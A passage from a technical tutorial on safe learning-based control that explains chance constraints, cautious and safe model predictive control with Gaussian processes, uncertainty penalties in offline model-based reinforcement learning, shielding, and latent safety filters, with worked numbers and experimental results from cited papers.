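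Expected squared error still doesn't account for limits. In the earlier two-action example, action A had a predicted position of 0.5 and a sigma of 0.1, and the position had to stay below 1.0. Suppose a third action, C, has a predicted position of 0 and a sigma of 0.5. With a target at zero, the expected squared error is 0.25 for C and 0.26 for A, so the planner picks C. But C has a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit, about 80,000 times A's chance. If crossing the limit means hitting a wall, reducing the expected squared error by 0.01 is a poor reason to take that risk.

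### Turning a probability into a margin

A chance constraint states the acceptable risk directly. Let the predicted position be Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, let the limit be $b$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable probability of crossing it. The probability of staying below the limit is $\Phi((b-\mu)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Requiring this to be at least $1-\varepsilon$ and rearranging gives

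$$\mu + z\sigma \le b, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

The planner can treat the constraint as an ordinary limit on the mean, moved inwards by $z\sigma$. Engineers call this distance a back-off. For a 5% risk, $z$ is 1.645.

| Action | Predicted position | Sigma | Position plus 1.645 sigmas | Allowed with a limit of 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.66 | Yes |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.39 | No |
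| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | Yes |

A designer who accepts only a 1% risk would use $z = 2.33$. This also rules out C, while A still passes easily. If further data reduced B's sigma to 0.36, B would satisfy the 5% constraint.

The margin is reliable only if the stated sigma is accurate. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated value, a plan that uses its full 5% risk allowance has a 21% chance of violating the constraint.

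The constraint also applies to only one limit at one time step. With ten limits, a planner can keep the total risk below 5% by allowing 0.5% for each, which raises $z$ to 2.58. Risk over time is harder to handle. A plan with a 5% risk at each of 30 steps would cross the limit at least once with probability 79% if errors at different steps were independent, but only 5% if they were perfectly correlated. Dividing the 5% among the steps keeps the total risk at or below 5% in either case, but it raises $z$ to about 2.9 and leaves the plan much less room. Replanning makes this problem less severe.

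### Cautious model predictive control

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, combined these pieces in a controller that can run on real hardware. It starts with a nominal model $f$, which engineers derive from physics or fit roughly, and uses a GP to learn only the remaining error $g$:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + B_d\left(g(x_k, u_k) + w_k\right)$$

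Here $w_k$ is noise, and the matrix $B_d$ selects the parts of the state that the error can affect. For a car, the GP needs to learn only errors in the velocities, much as in MC-PILCO. This saves data and computation, and the nominal model lets the machine operate while it collects its first measurements.

At each time step, the controller uses one of the Gaussian approximations from the previous section to propagate a mean and covariance $\Sigma$ along the candidate plan. It moves every limit inwards by the corresponding back-off and minimises the expected cost. For a quadratic cost with weight matrix $Q$, the expected cost is the cost of the mean plus $\mathrm{tr}(Q\Sigma)$, which is the multivariable version of adding $\sigma^2$.

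The researchers first simulated an underwater vehicle that had to change its pitch angle from 0 to 30 degrees, back to 0, and then to 45. The pitch was allowed to fall at most 10 degrees below the reference. The GP began with no real data and learned during the dive, and the back-off was two standard deviations. The researchers compared the GP-based controller with a linear one that used the same cost function but ignored both the nonlinear friction and the uncertainty. The linear controller broke the pitch limit during both large changes of angle, and the GP-based controller kept to the limit considerably better.

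In the more demanding test, the researchers used remote-controlled race cars and computed a new plan every 20 milliseconds. The nominal controller drove 20 laps erratically, with several small collisions. The researchers fitted the GP to 325 data points from those laps and then drove another 20 laps with the cautious controller.

| | Nominal controller | GP-based controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
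| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average error of one-step predictions | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Plans ready within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The cautious car was therefore faster as well as safer. The nominal controller reached higher top speeds but often had trouble when braking for slow corners.

It's hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the variance, because the nominal controller lacked both the GP's correction to the mean and the tightened constraints. The correction alone more than halved the prediction error. Hewing and colleagues credit both the better model and the caution, which seems plausible, but they didn't test a controller with the corrected mean and the full track width, which would have separated the two effects.

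The controller was also only mildly cautious. It narrowed the track by one standard deviation of the predicted position, measured in the direction of greatest uncertainty. For a straight boundary, this corresponds to a 16% chance of crossing, the same risk as for action B. It narrowed the track for only the first 20 of the 30 predicted steps and used the mean alone for the rest. These choices make sense for a toy car that replans 50 times a second and can survive a bump, but they fall far short of guaranteeing safety.

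### When every plan breaks a constraint

As sigma grows along a plan, the back-offs can use up the available space. On a track with a half-width of 1.0, a back-off of 1.1 leaves no allowed position, so the optimiser returns no solution.

One common response is a soft constraint, which lets the planner exceed the limit but adds a heavy penalty to the objective when it does. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses this approach for industrial batch processes. According to the paper, a soft constraint gives up the guarantee that the limits hold with the desired confidence, although the penalty still strongly discourages unsafe actions.

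*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows the consequences of having no fallback by comparing two controllers in simulation. A cart on a rail that ended at 3.0 had to move from position −2 to 2.6 while keeping a pole upright. One controller used chance constraints and approximate propagation. The other, SafeMPC, also had to maintain a separate plan for returning to a known safe region. Each ran for eight episodes, with six repetitions.

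| Steps planned ahead for performance | Failures with chance constraints | Failures with SafeMPC | Cost with chance constraints | Cost with SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With five steps, the chance-constrained controller's horizon was too short to detect that an action would cause trouble later. A 15-step horizon removed this problem, but the optimiser seems to have had more difficulty finding any feasible plan, and the controller had no backup. SafeMPC never failed, and with the longest horizon its cost was only about 7% higher. But its designers built its backup controller from a linearised version of the true dynamics, which a controller learning the dynamics from data wouldn't have.

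### Keeping a way back

SafeMPC comes from Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*. Instead of a Gaussian, it predicts a reachable set, a region that contains the next state whatever the true dynamics are, provided that they lie inside the GP's confidence band. The regions are ellipsoids. At each step of a plan, the controller does the following:

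1. It moves the centre of the ellipsoid using the known model plus the posterior mean.
2. It stretches or shrinks the ellipsoid according to the linearised known model.
3. It widens the result by $\beta\sigma$ at the centre, where $\beta$ is the confidence multiplier from the theory of GP error bounds.
4. It widens the result again to cover the linearisation error and the amount by which the unknown dynamics could vary across the ellipsoid.

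A plan is acceptable if every ellipsoid lies within the limits and the last one lies inside a known safe region, where a backup controller can keep the machine indefinitely. For a car on a motorway, the safe region might consist of states in which the car is driving slowly in the middle of a lane.

The controller applies the first action of the plan and then searches for a new plan. If it finds none, it follows the rest of the old plan, which still ends in the safe region, and then switches to the backup controller. A failed search therefore reduces performance somewhat but doesn't endanger the machine.

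Koller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system stays within its limits at every time step. This guarantee is much stronger than one that allows a separate 5% risk of violation at each step. The proof assumes that the RKHS norm of the model error has a known bound, that there are limits on how fast the dynamics can vary, and that the designer already has the backup controller and its safe region.

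Replacing an ordinary planner's action with the nearest safe one might give the same protection with less computation, but it can keep the agent from finding a better safe action. The 2019 paper gives a small example. An agent at position 0 can stay or move one step either way. Position −1 is the most rewarding but unsafe, while position 1 is safe and somewhat rewarding. The planner always chooses to move to −1 and the filter always changes this to staying put, so the agent never tries moving to 1. SafeMPC avoids this by optimising a performance plan and a return plan together and requiring them to share their first action.

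### Why reachable sets grow

Suppose the next state is $x + u + g(x)$. At the centre of the predicted set, the GP's confidence band limits the error in $g$ to 0.05. Away from the centre, $g$ can change by up to 0.2 per unit of distance. If the set has radius $r$ now and the actions are fixed in advance, the next radius is

$$r' = 1.2\,r + 0.05$$

Now let the planned action include a correction that cancels half of any deviation from the centre. The formula becomes

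$$r' = (0.5 + 0.2)\,r + 0.05$$

| Steps ahead | Radius with fixed actions | Radius with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 0.17 |

If the limits are 1.0 away on either side, no plan with fixed actions is feasible beyond eight steps, even one that stays exactly in the middle. With feedback, the radius never exceeds 0.17. The one-step uncertainty is the same in both columns. The fixed-action prediction is too pessimistic because it assumes that the controller won't correct the machine when it drifts off course.

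Both Koller and colleagues and Hewing and colleagues therefore include feedback in the prediction, although the race car's predictions did not use it. The plan then has to reserve some of the machine's steering or thrust for corrections. Choosing the feedback is also difficult. In SafeMPC, Koller and colleagues fixed it in advance because optimising it along with the plan seemed too demanding, both numerically and computationally.

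A shorter horizon is an easier remedy. In simulated pendulum experiments, Koller and colleagues got the best results with a four-step return plan. A one-step plan kept the pendulum too close to the safe region, and the final ellipsoid of a five-step plan was often too large to fit inside that region. The performance plan can still be longer than the return plan, just as a racing driver looks far ahead to choose a line through a corner but needs much less planning for an emergency stop.

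Engineers can also set back-offs by simulation instead of deriving them from worst-case sets. They draw many possible dynamics functions from the GP posterior, run the complete controller on each, and count how many runs break a limit. If too many do, they increase the back-offs and try again. Because the simulated controller replans and corrects errors as the real one would, the back-offs can be much smaller than those from open-loop predictions. If 300 fresh runs with the final back-offs produce no violations, the engineers can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. But this rate applies to dynamics functions drawn from the posterior. If the GP's lengthscale is too long, all 300 sampled functions are too smooth, and the controller could pass the test but break limits more often on the real system.

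### Safe regions from one-step predictions

Uncertainty accumulates in a reachable set because each prediction builds on the last. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) avoids this chain by checking only single steps against a Lyapunov function $v(x)$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a pendulum relative to its resting position. If every step from every state in the region $v(x) \le c$ reduces $v$, the system can never leave that region and eventually reaches the target.

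With a learned model, $v$ has to decrease for every next state inside the confidence band. For example, let $v(x) = x^2$. From $x = 0.5$, the model predicts a next state of 0.3, give or take 0.1. The worst case is 0.4, and since 0.16 is less than 0.25, the state passes. From $x = 1$, the model predicts 0.7, give or take 0.4. The worst case is 1.1, so $v$ could rise from 1 to 1.21 and the state fails. If more data reduced the uncertainty there to 0.2, the state would pass and the safe region could grow. The posterior mean is closer to the target than the current state in both cases, so a planner that used only the mean would treat both states as safe.

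Berkenkamp and colleagues check this condition on a grid of states, adding a margin to cover the states between grid points. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting region is safe for the current policy. They assume a noise-free system, smooth dynamics and policies, a valid $\beta$, a suitable Lyapunov function, and an initial policy that is safe in some small region.

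In a simulation with an inverted pendulum, the initial model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the estimated safe region had grown well beyond the initial estimate but still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

This method is practical only for small systems. A pendulum has two state variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 states. A drone that moves in a vertical plane has six, so a grid at the same resolution has a trillion. The region is also specific to one policy, so the algorithm has to recompute it whenever the policy changes. It can do so between trials, since the last verified policy remains safe to use in the meantime.

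### Keeping a plan feasible while the model learns

A controller is recursively feasible if having a feasible plan now ensures that it will have one at every later step. SafeMPC comes without a proof of this property and relies on its fallback instead. More recent methods come with a proof and also make the predicted sets smaller.

Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, replace the chain of ellipsoids with a tube of radius $\delta$ around the planned path. Before operation, they design a feedback law and a measure of distance, called a contraction metric, under which the feedback draws neighbouring trajectories together at a known rate $\rho$. The radius then follows a single equation:

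$$\dot\delta = -(\rho - L_G)\,\delta + G_M\,\beta\sigma(z) + E_M$$

Here $z$ is the planned state and $L_G$ is the fastest rate at which the unknown dynamics can push trajectories apart. The constant $G_M$ scales the model error, and $E_M$ accounts for outside disturbances such as wind. If $\rho$ is larger than $L_G$ and $\sigma$ stays constant, the tube settles at a radius of $(G_M\beta\sigma + E_M)/(\rho - L_G)$. The planner can therefore keep the tube narrow by choosing flight paths through regions where $\sigma$ is small.

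The researchers tested this on a simulated drone that had to fly over a hill while the air near the ground exerted an unknown force on it. The ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues grew so fast, largely because linearisation errors accumulated, that the calculation failed after about one second of predicted flight. The new tube stayed bounded over the full 7.5-second horizon.

New data can also leave the planner without a feasible plan, even when it reduces uncertainty. Suppose the GP's band for an unknown force runs from −1.0 to 1.0, and the current plan is safe for any force in that range. After a new measurement, the band runs from 0.2 to 1.2. It is narrower, but it includes forces between 1.0 and 1.2 that the old plan can't handle, so a feasible plan may no longer exist. Dubied and colleagues solve this by keeping several successive GPs and using only the overlap of their bands, here 0.2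 to 1.0. The overlap can never grow. They also let the optimiser combine old and new posterior means, so the previous plan always remains an option.

These changes allow a proof that the method remains recursively feasible and safe for all time with a chosen probability, and that the planned path converges to the target. In the drone simulation, learning during flight brought the drone to the terminal region around its target 6% sooner and lowered the tracking cost by 9%, compared with the same method without new data. These gains are modest and come from one short flight, but they might be larger with a worse initial model.

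Prajapat and colleagues get recursive feasibility by discarding the sampled functions that are inconsistent with the observed motion, which keeps the remaining predictions close to those used for the previous plan. They also need a terminal region that is safe under all the sampled functions.

The experiments are less rigorous than the theorems. Koller and colleagues and Berkenkamp and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative, and Dubied and colleagues assumed a value of 3. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that their condition then holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states together. The SafeOpt tests by Fiedler and colleagues showed how unreliable a fixed multiplier of 2 can be. The drone simulation used limits on the slope of the unknown force that were calculated from the true function, which a real learner wouldn't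 know. Its solver needed 89 milliseconds per iteration and could use up to 50 iterations, so planning could take much longer than the 150-millisecond time step. The simulations are good evidence that the sets are small enough to plan with, but they don't test the stated probabilities of safety.

### Bounding harm with a posterior over world models

Some researchers have applied the same reasoning to general agents, replacing the GP with a posterior over whole models of the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds on the probability that an action causes harm when the true model is unknown. A guardrail could then block any action whose bound is too high.

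Their bound for data that needn't be independent relies on a property of Bayesian updating. If one of the models is true, the chance that its posterior weight ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight is at most $\delta$. A guardrail can therefore use the highest probability of harm predicted by any model above this threshold. Like a constraint on a reachable set, this guards against the worst case among plausible models. For a true model with a prior weight of 1% and a $\delta$ of 5%, the threshold is 0.0005, so up to 2,000 models could each block an action. With little data, the guardrail might block nearly every action.

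*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealised agent that chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward over a set of plausible models. The agent can hand control to a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe, whose role is similar to that of SafeMPC's backup controller. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often.

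Both results require the agent's model class to include the true model, or something suitably close to it, with positive prior weight. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm that it can evaluate in every model. Searching a rich class for the most dangerous plausible model is computationally much harder than evaluating a GP's variance, and neither paper gives a practical method for doing it at scale.

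## Keeping the agent away from unfamiliar states

Constraints require explicit limits, and for many tasks nobody can write them all down. For example, a robot arm pulling blocks out of a tower can topple it in more ways than an engineer could list. The agent can instead use its dynamics model's uncertainty as a warning and avoid states where the model has little data. It can subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward, end imagined rollouts where the model becomes unreliable, or hand control to a backup policy.

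Penalties and early endings became popular in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't act in the real environment during training. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward for an untried action, the agent can't discover the error by trying the action.

### A price on uncertainty

MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a policy inside a learned model:

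1. It fits an ensemble of neural networks to the recorded data.
2. It generates short rollouts in the model, starting from recorded states.
3. At every imagined step, it lowers the predicted reward $\hat r$ according to an uncertainty score $u$ from the ensemble.
4. It trains an ordinary model-free learner on these rollouts, mixed with the real data.

The penalised reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \kappa\,u(s,a)$$

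where $\kappa$ is the risk coefficient. Suppose the rewards are accurate, and $\kappa u(s,a)$ is always at least as large as the model's error in the discounted value of the next state. The total penalised reward over a full rollout is then, on average, no higher than the real reward. A policy that scores well under the penalty must therefore do at least as well in reality.

In practice $\kappa$ is a tuning knob. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between four plans:

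| Plan | Predicted reward | Total uncertainty | Real reward | Score, κ = 1 | Score, κ = 2.5 | Score, κ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 7.5 | −2 |
| Slightly shorter route | 14 | 3 | 13 | 11 | 6.5 | −22 |
| Untried shortcut | 20 | 10 | −5 | 10 | −5 | −100 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $\kappa$ is below about 0.86, the robot takes the shortcut and gets −5. Between 0.86 and 2 it takes the slightly shorter route, which is the best choice. Between 2 and 10 it keeps to the usual route, and above 10 it never leaves.

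In this example, the penalised score is a true lower bound for every plan only if $\kappa$ is at least 2.5, but with $\kappa = 2.5$ the robot earns 10 when it could have earned 13. A designer who sees only the predictions and the uncertainty cannot tell that $\kappa = 1$ would have been a better choice.

### Ending the rollout

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues also introduced in 2020, uses a threshold. If $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the predictions of two networks in the ensemble, their largest disagreement is

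$$d(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\|f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\|$$

The agent receives the ordinary predicted reward until $d$ exceeds the threshold. The rollout then ends in an artificial "halt" state with a reward of $-\kappa$.

This changes which plans are penalised. Suppose the slightly shorter route has 30 steps with an uncertainty of 0.1 each, while most of the shortcut's uncertainty comes from its third step. With a per-step threshold of 0.5, the shorter route keeps its full predicted reward of 14 and the shortcut ends at step three. A threshold that is too low would end nearly every rollout that departs from the recorded behaviour, and one that is too high would end none.

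The halting penalty matters most when every step has a negative reward. If each step gives a reward of −1, a 30-step route totals −30, but halting at an unfamiliar state after three steps ends the episode with a total of −3. Without a penalty of more than 27, the agent would learn to seek out unfamiliar states to finish early.

Newer methods outperform both. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, compare results on the locomotion part of D4RL, a standard set of recorded data from simulated running, hopping and walking robots. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert, MOPO averages 70.3, while the later methods MOBILE, SUMO and VIPO average 80.0, 81.5 and 83.6. These later methods are still conservative, although some, such as VIPO, penalise inconsistent value estimates.

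### Failure with a perfect model

If these penalties work by keeping the agent away from model errors, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty becomes zero.

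| Robot and data | Learned model with MOBILE's penalty | True dynamics, penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

HalfCheetah mostly held up, but the other two robots usually failed. The cause was the short rollouts, which designers use to stop model errors from accumulating. The learner estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ from its own estimate for the next state:

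$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

Suppose the recorded positions lie between −2 and 2, each step covers at most 1, and rollouts last ten steps. The agent can then reach positions between 11 and 12 only on the tenth step. Such a position appears in the data as a next state $s'$, but never as a starting state $s$, so the learner uses its estimated value without ever correcting it. If the estimate is too high, the policy steers towards that position and the updates spread the error to earlier states. Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach states.

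In a two-dimensional test environment, supplying correct values at only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of all states, restored learning. On the standard benchmark, it would have taken rewards of around 100 million to explain the inflated value estimates, but the sampled rewards stayed below 10, so optimistic reward predictions can't have been the cause.

Uncertainty penalties had been helping partly by coincidence, because ensembles tend to disagree more far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. Sims and colleagues applied the caution to the value estimates instead, and got good results with both learned and true dynamics.

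High D4RL scores are therefore weak evidence that a penalty protects an agent from wrong dynamics. Sims and colleagues note that learned models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, so model error could matter more on harder tasks. The finding doesn't affect the earlier PILCO comparison, because PILCO adds up predicted costs over the whole horizon and has no learned value function to inflate.

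### Offline learning without a penalty

Ni and colleagues question whether offline agents need to be pessimistic. A conservative agent maximizes its result under the worst plausible model, whereas their method, NEUBAY, maximizes the average result over an ensemble of 100 models that approximates the posterior. Each imagined rollout uses one model throughout, and the policy keeps a memory of what has happened so far, so it can learn to test an uncertain option and adapt.

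The NEUBAY paper illustrates the difference with a choice between two slot machines. The recorded data show that the first pays out half the time and contain nothing about the second. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent always plays the first machine and wins about 50 of 100 rounds. NEUBAY instead tries the second briefly and then plays whichever is better. If the test takes 10 of the 100 rounds, the agent wins about 90 rounds when the second machine pays out 90% of the time, and about 46 when it pays out 10% of the time.

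On D4RL locomotion, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for the best conservative method. The gap was wider on NeoRL, a similar benchmark with narrower data (64.7 against 73.3), and widest on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze (28.8 against 64.9). NEUBAY achieved the best average score on 7 of 33 data sets and did relatively well where the recorded behaviour was poor. Pessimism is clearly not essential, but dropping it does not generally improve performance.

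The researchers also added a penalty to NEUBAY and varied its weight, which gives a direct view of what $\kappa$ does:

| Penalty weight κ | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | AntMaze, four solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |

The effect of the penalty varies widely between tasks, which averages don't show. On the medium Hopper data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, while on AntMaze even the smallest one ruined performance. The best penalty weight therefore has to be found separately for each task. Ni and colleagues tuned their settings by measuring performance in the true environment, which is common on these benchmarks but impossible for someone who has only recorded data.

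NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to end rollouts. It stops when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level in the recorded data, much as MOReL does but without the halting penalty. Rollouts often last between 64 and 512 steps, which reduces the edge-of-reach problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a rollout keeps 90% of its weight after 10 steps but less than 1% after 500. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement reduced the D4RL average to 22.5.

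Testing an unknown option is reasonable when the worst result is a lost round, but it's a poor policy for a machine that one bad action could destroy. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing penalties back in safety-critical applications.

### Steering around pedestrians

An agent can also use the penalty while it operates. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, simulated a vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving pedestrian. At each step, it compared 11 headings. Five neural networks, each run 20 times with different parts switched off at random, gave 100 estimates of the collision probability $P$ for each heading. The vehicle then chose the heading with the lowest value of

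$$\lambda_v\,\mathrm{Var}(P) + \lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}[P] + \lambda_g\,t_{\text{goal}}$$

where $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal. After training, the weights were 200 for the variance, 25 for the expected collision probability and 2 for time.

The weight on variance is very high. A heading certain to cause a collision adds 25 to the cost. If half the estimates are 0 and half are 1, the variance is 0.25 and the heading adds 62.5. If these were the only two options and the times to the goal were equal, the vehicle would choose the certain collision.

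The researchers tested the vehicle with observations unlike those in training by adding noise, dropping 20% of observations at random, or hiding the pedestrian's position or velocity. The variance, summed over the 11 headings, rose from 0.36 in familiar conditions to between 0.82 and 2.41. The vehicle had fewer collisions than one without the variance term in three of the four cases, and about the same number when observations were dropped.

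All four changes affected the sensors. Lütjens and colleagues also changed the pedestrian's behaviour, training the vehicle with cooperative pedestrians and testing it with uncooperative ones, but the uncertainty didn't rise significantly. They suggest that the networks may have been overconfident, or that the uncooperative pedestrians may have resembled the cooperative ones, which also walk in straight lines when they are far away. Either way, the uncertainty estimate didn't flag the kind of novelty that motivated the work.

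### Handing control to a backup policy

Shielding separates the caution from the learned policy. The policy can be any neural network, and a simpler controller takes over when its proposed action might leave the system in a state it can't recover from. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use a GP to decide when to switch:

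1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The GP predicts the result of that action, followed by up to $N$ steps under the backup controller, using moment matching as PILCO does.
3. At each step, the shield draws an ellipsoid that extends $z$ standard deviations from the predicted mean.
4. If every ellipsoid lies within the limits, and the last one lies inside a region where the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely, the proposed action goes ahead.
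5. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

For a single limit, the test in step 4 backs off by $z\sigma$, just as a chance constraint does. With a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, $z$ is about 4.3. If the predicted position is 0.5 and the limit is 1.0, the action can pass only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.12. An unfamiliar action usually fails because its ellipsoids are too large, wherever their centres are.

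Shielding resembles SafeMPC's return plan from the previous section, but the shield only accepts or rejects an action and doesn't search for a better one. The shield relies on moment matching and checks each limit and step separately, so the real risk can exceed the stated tolerance. The designer must also supply the backup controller and its safe region.

At the end of training, the shielded agent had a measured safety probability of 1.000 on all ten simulated tasks, averaged over five runs. CPO, a standard method that limits only the expected number of violations, was below 1.000 on eight of them. But the shield allowed some violations early in training, before the GP was calibrated, which is when protection would matter most for an expensive robot.

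Safety sometimes greatly reduced performance. In one cart-pole task that rewarded movement at a target speed, the shielded agent scored 30.7, while CPO scored 152.0 and was safe 98% of the time. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the shield gave control to the backup controller at every step, so the robot collected the full bonus for staying upright but nothing for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the difficulty of finding a large enough safe region for such a system.

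### Filters on learned world models

A GP is impractical when the input is a camera image. A world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how it will change. A safety filter can then work on latent states. Let $\ell(z)$ be negative when the latent state $z$ is a failure and positive otherwise. The filter learns a safety value,

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

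which is negative if the system will fail even with the best possible actions. When a proposed action leads to a value near or below zero, a backup policy takes over.

The weakness is that $V$ comes from imagined rollouts. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model of a simulated car whose training data never included one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image.

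Their filter, UNISafe, replaces $\ell(z)$ with

$$\min\left\{\ell(z),\ c\,(u_{\max} - u)\right\}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $u$ measures how much an ensemble disagrees about the transition. Any transition with $u$ above the threshold $u_{\max}$ counts as a failure, so the filter learns to turn back before it gets there. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly uses ensemble disagreement to mark out where the model is accurate enough to train a safety filter.

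Seo and colleagues set the threshold from held-out recordings so that few familiar transitions exceed it. This limits false alarms on familiar data but does not bound how many dangerous transitions stay below the threshold. In the car simulation, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states to 85%.

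They then tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one, with 1,000 random starting positions:

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty, including noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

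Adding disagreement to the plain filter cut failures by a third. The version that didn't separate noise from lack of data failed slightly less often, but only because it left many more attempts unfinished. This is good evidence that epistemic uncertainty is the better warning signal, though a 20% failure rate is still far from safe.

### Familiar but dangerous, unfamiliar but safe

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be wrong about familiar transitions. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, demonstrated this with a simulated car that entered a slippery patch and sped up by 50%. The training data contained 1,500 trajectories without the patch. UNISafe's networks had all learned the original dynamics, so their predictions still agreed, and the uncertainty score stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

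Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. When recent errors are large, it considers a wider range of possible latent states and uses the lowest safety value among them. This filter turned the car away in time. In another test, a real robot arm threw a tomato into a bin while the filter received outdated camera images. The filter rescued about twice as many failing attempts as the best of three older filters, including UNISafe. The researchers were testing their own method against its rivals, but the slippery patch still shows a real weakness in any score based on disagreement alone. Their method, however, can't react until a prediction has already gone wrong.

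A world model can also discard the information that would reveal a danger. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball moving through a maze with a block that only the camera could detect. In each of 600 pairs of scenes, the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other because the block was in a different place. The world model gave both scenes almost the same latent state. A safety filter built on the model rejected the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter used a trained hazard classifier, but an ensemble given the same latent states would also have failed to tell the scenes apart.

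The researchers set this filter to accept about 2% of hazards, and it rejected 30% of safe actions. About 17% of the recorded actions were hazards, so roughly 60% of its rejections were unnecessary. With the filter, a planner reached 39% of reachable goals, down from 72% without it. A separate encoder, trained only to predict hazards, tracked the block. A filter built on that encoder rejected 16% of safe actions, and the planner reached 72% of its goals, the same as with no filter.

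Filters that rely on disagreement can also be too cautious. In another of Cao and Bansal's simulations, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers altered the model's timing or delayed its observations, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the filters they compared. But it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. More data from those states could have shown which were harmless, but an agent can't collect that data if it always avoids them.

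## Using the variance to explore, and exploring within safety limits

An agent that stays where its model is accurate never finds out whether the states it avoids are dangerous or useful. The posterior variance is high in those states, and a measurement there would also teach the agent most. Control theorists have studied this conflict since the 1960s under the name dual control. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) traces the name to Feldbaum, who observed that optimal controllers for uncertain nonlinear systems tend to experiment as well as regulate. We can split what such a controller does into three parts:

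- It acts on its best guess of the dynamics.
- It is cautious, so it weakens actions whose effects are uncertain.
- It probes, choosing an action partly for what the result will reveal.

The methods in the last two sections have the first two parts. Any probing they do is accidental.

### Caution that stops learning
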